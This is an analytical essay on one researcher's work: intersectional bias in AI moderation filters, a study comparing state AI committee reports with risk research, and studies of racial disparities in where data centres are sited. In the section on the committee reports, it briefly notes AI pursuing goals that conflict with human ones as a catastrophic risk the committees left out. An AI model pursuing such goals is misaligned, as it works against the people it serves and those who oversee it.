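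In *Intersectionality and the problems of using artificial intelligence*, a handbook chapter he wrote alone, Thakur (2025) starts from intersectionality, the idea that race, gender and other traits combine to produce harms that studying each one separately would miss. His main objection is that platforms may recognise that identity matters but build systems that ignore these combinations. He argues that they also overlook how the AI they use to target users and recommend posts can spread several forms of oppression at once. Automated remedies may therefore make abuse worse, so he recommends building an intersectional approach into moderation systems.

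Suppose, for example, that a platform's filter catches 90% of the abuse aimed at white women and Black men, but only 70% of the abuse aimed at Black women and white men. If each group receives the same amount of abuse, the filter's catch rate is 80% for women, men, Black people and white people alike. Separate checks for race and gender would show no disparity, although the filter misses three times as much abuse of Black women as of white women.

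Checking combinations of race and gender is difficult because it requires data on both. This information is public for most candidates, but a platform would have to ask ordinary users or guess, and both raise privacy concerns. Results for small groups are also unreliable, and the 2020 sample included only four Asian-American women. A platform could avoid much of this difficulty by testing its filter on a fixed set of labelled posts, with enough examples for each combination, instead of collecting data on everyone.

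Thakur's claim that automation may make things worse is harder to establish, because it depends on what would replace automation. Human moderators make mistakes too, and even Thakur's trained coders often disagreed about what counted as abuse. A biased filter could still remove more abuse of Black women than a small team of people would. The claim is more persuasive for recommendation systems, because they can spread an abusive post to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

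Newer models weaken some of the technical objections. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, labelled 3,000 tweets from the 2020 presidential campaign and reported an F1 score of 0.53 for automatically detecting hateful and offensive ones. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are offensive with the share of offensive posts found, with 1 as a perfect score. Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, identified sexist or racist text with 55–67% accuracy when given one example or none, and up to 85% when given several.

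Those scores are a poor guide to current models, which are much better at following a written definition and using the rest of a conversation to work out whom an insult is aimed at. With web access, they can also check many factual claims. These improvements remove much of the 2022 case against automated coding, but they don't refute the chapter's argument, because a model can be more accurate on average and still do worse for one group, and a platform can recommend abuse that its filter misses.

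The 2024 team also discarded posts that were not in English, so it missed any Spanish-language abuse of Latina candidates. This may be one reason their rate of abuse was only average that year, when they had received the most abuse of any group of women in 2020. CDT also had a fellow in 2024 for content moderation in languages of the Global South. Thakur's own publications include work on what multilingual language models mean for fairness between languages, according to George Washington University.

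In both candidate studies, Thakur's team recommended that platforms set clear rules against attacks based on race or gender, regularly assess the risks and give independent researchers better access to data. For the 2020 election, the team could use a Twitter data service for academics, but for 2024 it had to collect posts by automating X's search page.

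## Work on AI and civil rights at George Washington University since 2026

Thakur left CDT in January 2026 for George Washington University Law School, where he became the first director of the Multiracial Democracy Project's new Emerging Technologies Initiative. The initiative, now called the Fair Technology Initiative, aims to give civil rights organisations the expertise to influence rules on AI. The Project says it also has initiatives on political representation and the federal courts.

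Spencer Overton, a law professor, founded the project and is its faculty director. The Multiracial Democracy Project's *Publications and Resources* lists articles by Overton on both the racial harms AI could do to democracy and AI's possible benefits. The project's premise, according to GW Law's (2026) announcement of the initiative, is that AI will reproduce existing inequalities unless people deliberately build in safeguards. While at CDT, Thakur had argued much the same about content moderation.

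He and Arturo Carrillo, another law professor there, are developing a framework for judging how state AI bills would affect civil rights. They chose the states because states make most American AI policy. The announcement gave no criteria, and good ones will need to be quite specific. For example, two bills might both require companies to test hiring software for bias, but only one might let rejected applicants see the results and sue. A framework that only checked whether a bill mentions bias would score them the same.

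On 12 and 13 March the project held a meeting on AI and antidiscrimination law at Stanford Law School, with research centres from Stanford and Harvard. Overton gave the opening and closing remarks and Thakur helped run a session. One of the topics was how to detect discrimination by AI systems and prove it in court.

### What state AI committees worry about

Thakur and five co-authors also published *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The paper compares reports from 18 state AI committees with academic research on AI risks. It uses the March 2025 version of a risk database, the latest at the time, so much of the work probably dates from 2025, when Thakur was still at CDT.

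The team first scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. Benefits got more attention than risks. In government services, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

The team then matched each risk in the reports to the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. Civil rights concerns were more common in the reports than in those documents. Half the committees mentioned that AI may work less well for some groups than others, compared with 17% of the documents. The team was more critical of the committees' remedies. Committees tended to treat bias as a fault that a risk assessment could find in a model, and said little about what to do when bias comes from unequal housing or policing. Many recommendations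 were also vague. Georgia's committee wanted the state to keep updating its laws but did not say which ones. New Jersey's committee stressed the needs of underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

The committees paid much less attention to catastrophic risks. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, though 48% of the documents did. Only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the documents. Migineishvili and her co-authors describe such scenarios as "high-risk, low-likelihood" and say the committees underemphasised them. This seems to be the closest Thakur has come in print to discussing catastrophic AI risk. The paper does not estimate how likely these scenarios are, so it reveals little about how much he worries about them.

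Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The authors highlighted a risk if its standardised residual, a measure of how far a count is from the expected one, was at least 1.28 in either direction. Chance alone could produce up to about five such results among 24 risks, but it cannot plausibly explain a gap between none of 18 reports and almost half of 65 documents. A better explanation is that the researchers who compiled the documents had set out to list AI's risks, while the committees had broader jobs, a mismatch the authors acknowledge. Some of the reports are also old, and Vermont's dates from 2020, before ChatGPT.

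### Data centres and race

Thakur's largest study at George Washington so far is the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI*, published on 19 November 2026. It is about where companies put data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services. He wrote it with Samantha Bradshaw, who directs a centre on security and technology at American University, and Nirvana Saboorian, a law student at George Washington.

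News reports about pollution from data centres in Black and brown communities in Memphis, Tennessee, gave Thakur and Bradshaw the idea, according to Gault (2026), in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*. They wanted to know whether such cases fitted a national pattern. The team combined the locations of 5,291 data centres with data on about 81,000 census tracts, small areas that typically have around 4,000 residents. Compared with white neighbourhoods in the same state, the odds of hosting a data centre were:

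- 2.2 times as high in majority-Black neighbourhoods;
- 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods;
- 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian neighbourhoods.

Racial disparities remained after the team accounted for population, household income, education, land costs and distance from major transmission lines. The team also used state fixed effects, so it compared neighbourhoods only with others in the same state. Otherwise, a state with many data centres and many Black residents could create a national disparity even if companies ignored race within every state.

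Odds are not the same as probabilities. If p is the probability that a neighbourhood has a data centre, then:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of white neighbourhoods had one. Their odds would be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Odds 2.2 times as high would be about 0.116, which is a probability of 10.4% (0.116 ÷ 1.116). Odds 4.2 times as high would give a probability of 18.1%, which is only 3.6 times 5%.

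The difference between odds and probability matters most for common events. Multiplying the odds by 2.2 raises a probability of 50% to only 69%. But data centres are rare. Even if each of the 5,291 were in a different tract, only about 6.5% of tracts would have one. Gault's headline, "twice as likely", is therefore a reasonable approximation for Black neighbourhoods.

### Is redlining the cause?

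Redlining was the practice of denying people of colour loans and other opportunities, which helped confine them to particular neighbourhoods. The name comes from federal maps of the 1930s that marked supposedly risky areas in red. Thakur and Bradshaw think this history explains some of the disparity. Utilities often ran transmission lines through majority-Black neighbourhoods, and developers now build data centres near those lines because the centres need a lot of electricity.

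This is plausible, but it cannot easily explain the disparity that remains after the team accounted for transmission lines. But if redlining made land cheaper and brought power lines, adjusting for land costs and power lines removes some of redlining's effect, so the adjusted figures understate it. Redlining also poorly explains why the odds are highest in majority-Asian neighbourhoods, many of which grew up long after the redlining maps were drawn.

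NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study of 4,283 data centres, 97.5% of them in metropolitan areas or around smaller cities. The best predictor of their location was local electricity capacity. They also clustered near IT workers and fast internet. Closed coal plants attracted new data centres because the grid connections were still there.

Thakur and his co-authors write that their results hold "even though" data centres cluster around cities, which are often more diverse. But that clustering could itself produce the results. A comparison within Illinois compares neighbourhoods in Chicago, whose metropolitan area has 241 data centres, with farming districts downstate. The San Jose area, in Silicon Valley, has 130 data centres, many Asian-American residents and many technology companies. Gault's list of controls does not include local generating capacity, internet speed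 or IT workers. Comparing neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area, while controlling for those factors, would be a better test of whether race matters beyond them.

### Other studies of where data centres go

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, found that companies do not systematically put data centres in places that are poorer or less white, which seems to contradict Thakur's conclusion. They compared the tracts for 5,105 sites, including ones that companies had only announced, with the rest of the country.

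| Census tracts | White share of residents | Median income | Rural share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre opened 2010–2023 | 50% | $95,216 | 8% |
| Data centre opened 2024–2025 | 55% | $112,908 | 22% |
| Data centre planned for 2026–2030 | 60% | $91,608 | 41% |
| No data centre | 58% | about $85,700 | about 22% |

The first row supports Thakur's finding. Tracts that received data centres up to 2023 were noticeably less white than the others, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For 2024–2025 the difference was too small to rule out chance, and the planned sites are in slightly whiter places than average. The two studies are therefore consistent if most of Thakur's 5,291 data centres are older. Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues also compared simple averages, without Thakur's controls, and some of the planned sites will never open.

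Thakur and his co-authors found a similar split by type of data centre. Smaller "co-location" facilities, often in buildings that also serve as network hubs, are more common in communities of colour. Companies such as Meta and Google mostly build their largest sites, called hyperscale data centres, in white rural areas. Memphis, which inspired the study, is an exception because the AI company xAI has been building very large sites in and around the south of the city.

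A count of sites also gives a small network hub the same weight as a huge campus. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues report that data centres opened in 2010–2023 had an average capacity of 21 megawatts, while those opening or planned for 2024–2030 average about 100. If Thakur's team had counted megawatts instead, the racial disparity would probably have been smaller, and it might reverse in future. But a large rural site may have few neighbours, so neither sites nor megawatts measure harm very well.

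In *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, Hampton and Nost (2025) studied 550 data centres that the US Environmental Protection Agency regulates. About 4 million people live within a mile of them. These people are disproportionately people of colour but usually not disproportionately poor, and their air is worse than the national median. Among these areas, those with more residents of colour tend to have dirtier air. The measurements cover pollution from every source, so much of it might come from traffic or old factories rather than the data centres.

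A study of 81 data centres in Washington State provides less evidence. Nearly half were in tracts that scored 7 or more on the state's index of environmental health problems, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers*. About 40% of all tracts score that high, because the state divides them into ten equal groups. The index also combines pollution, race and poverty, so it cannot separate race from the other factors.

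Together, these studies are good evidence that existing data centres are more common in less white neighbourhoods. They do not support the claim that developers mainly look for poor neighbourhoods, and they do not show how much of the racial pattern would remain if neighbourhoods were compared only with others in the same city. They also give some reason to expect a different pattern in the next few years.

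### Racial impact statements

Thakur and his co-authors recommend zoning rules written for data centres, more attention to racial equity in planning, and racial impact statements. The statements would work much like environmental impact statements, setting out how a project would affect different racial groups before officials approve it.

ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) describes a $2 billion data centre in Augusta, Georgia, that officials authorised in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who had bought a house ten minutes' walk away, found out only after the approval.

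The article also gives figures from Zoned Out, a Harvard project. Communities that had a hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those without one were roughly 60% people of colour. Officials blocked 66% of projects that had a hearing and approved 80% of those that did not. Hearings may well help residents stop a project, but officials may also hold them where opposition is already strong, so the difference in outcomes does not show how many projects a hearing would have stopped in Augusta or elsewhere. The racial difference does not show that officials withheld hearings because of race, since they may have used different procedures for large rural projects and smaller urban ones.

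An impact statement could give residents the facts in time to object. It would not change the cheap land and power connections that attracted the developer, and a council that rejected a site because of its neighbours' race could face a constitutional challenge. Some of the other remedies avoid the constitutional problem because they need not mention race. A city could require a hearing for every data centre, keep generators away from homes and limit noise. If data centres are more common near people of colour, these rules would help those residents most.

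Moving a data centre also moves its noise and fumes to someone else. It does little to reduce the national total of data centre pollution, since Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues attribute only about 3% of its projected growth from 2024 to 2030 to changes in location. They attribute the other 97% to the construction of more data centres.

### The argument against race-neutral rules

Thakur (2026) argues that judges and social media companies make the same mistake by relying on race-neutral rules, which treat everyone alike without taking race into account. The article, *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, appeared in Tech Policy Press in August.

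His legal example is *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court decision on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Voters had used Section 2 to challenge electoral maps that weakened the influence of racial minorities. Thakur writes that Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion makes such challenges nearly impossible. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan said voters would now have to prove a racial motive as well as a loss of voting strength. Thakur expects the number of Black members of Congress to fall as states redraw their maps.

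His example from social media is Facebook, whose AI tools reportedly treated hate speech the same whether its target was white or Black, even though abuse of people of colour was more severe. Moderation systems can also mistake posts about racism for racist posts, so they hide or remove what people of colour write about their own experience. Platforms often include a writer's intent in their rules on hate speech, which is hard for people to judge and probably harder for software.

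Thakur combines two objections here, that a rule ignores race and that people can challenge its results only if they prove bad intent. A platform could ignore race when it judges each post, but still measure whether its mistakes fall more heavily on Black users and fix the system if they do. That would be a race-neutral rule without an intent test. Section 2 leaves less room for this, because a complaint about a group's voting power has to identify the group.

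There are good arguments for race-neutral rules. The Constitution promises equal protection to each person, and the voters who challenged Louisiana's map objected that the state had sorted them by race to create a second majority-Black district. Online, a race-conscious rule could raise the same privacy concerns as collecting data on users' race to check a filter for bias. If a rule protects some groups more than others, new owners or a new government could change which groups it protects. Users may also accept a decision more readily if they know it would have been the same for anyone.

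Thakur's best reply is that the same treatment can produce unequal results when people start from unequal positions. If Black users receive the worst abuse, a filter that gives every insult the same priority leaves them worse off than other users. Facebook could fix much of this by prioritizing the most severe abuse, without recording anyone's race. Race would still influence the rule, because whoever writes the severity scale has to know why a racial slur does more harm than an insult about someone's haircut. This is a modest version of the "race-conscious" moderation he wants, and it answers most of the privacy objection.

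His other proposals would take some decisions away from courts and large companies. They include proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote, and networks of smaller platforms where each community sets its own moderation rules. He also wants users to have more control over the systems that choose what they see. Proportional representation is itself race-neutral, an advantage he does not spell out. Minority voters can win seats without anyone drawing a district around them. Smaller platforms might protect their own members well but could do little about abuse elsewhere.

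### Intent and data centres

Thakur told Gault that he doubted developers were deliberately choosing communities of colour. "It's just how embedded race is with all these other factors," he said. Aino Halonen, who led the Harvard project, called the same disparities "targeting" in comments to ABC News. Thakur's description fits the evidence better, because a map of data centres cannot show why developers chose the sites.

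It also fits his argument in August that a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. He was less cautious about motives there. The article's title says the Supreme Court and technology companies "weaponize" race-neutrality, and he suggests that Meta chose race-neutral moderation to avoid conservative criticism or to please the Trump administration. These claims about intent need their own evidence. He links to press reports, which is more evidence than he had for the motives of anonymous abusers in his 2024 article with Finkel.

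*Redlining in the Age of AI* would prove very little under a legal test that requires proof of intent, since its lead author doubts that anyone meant to discriminate. Some American civil rights laws have instead allowed claims of disparate impact, which start from unequal results. The defendant can then justify a decision by showing a legitimate need, such as a grid connection, but the other side can still win by showing that a less harmful option would have met the same need. The study could help residents start such a case, but they would also need evidence about the particular site and the alternatives.
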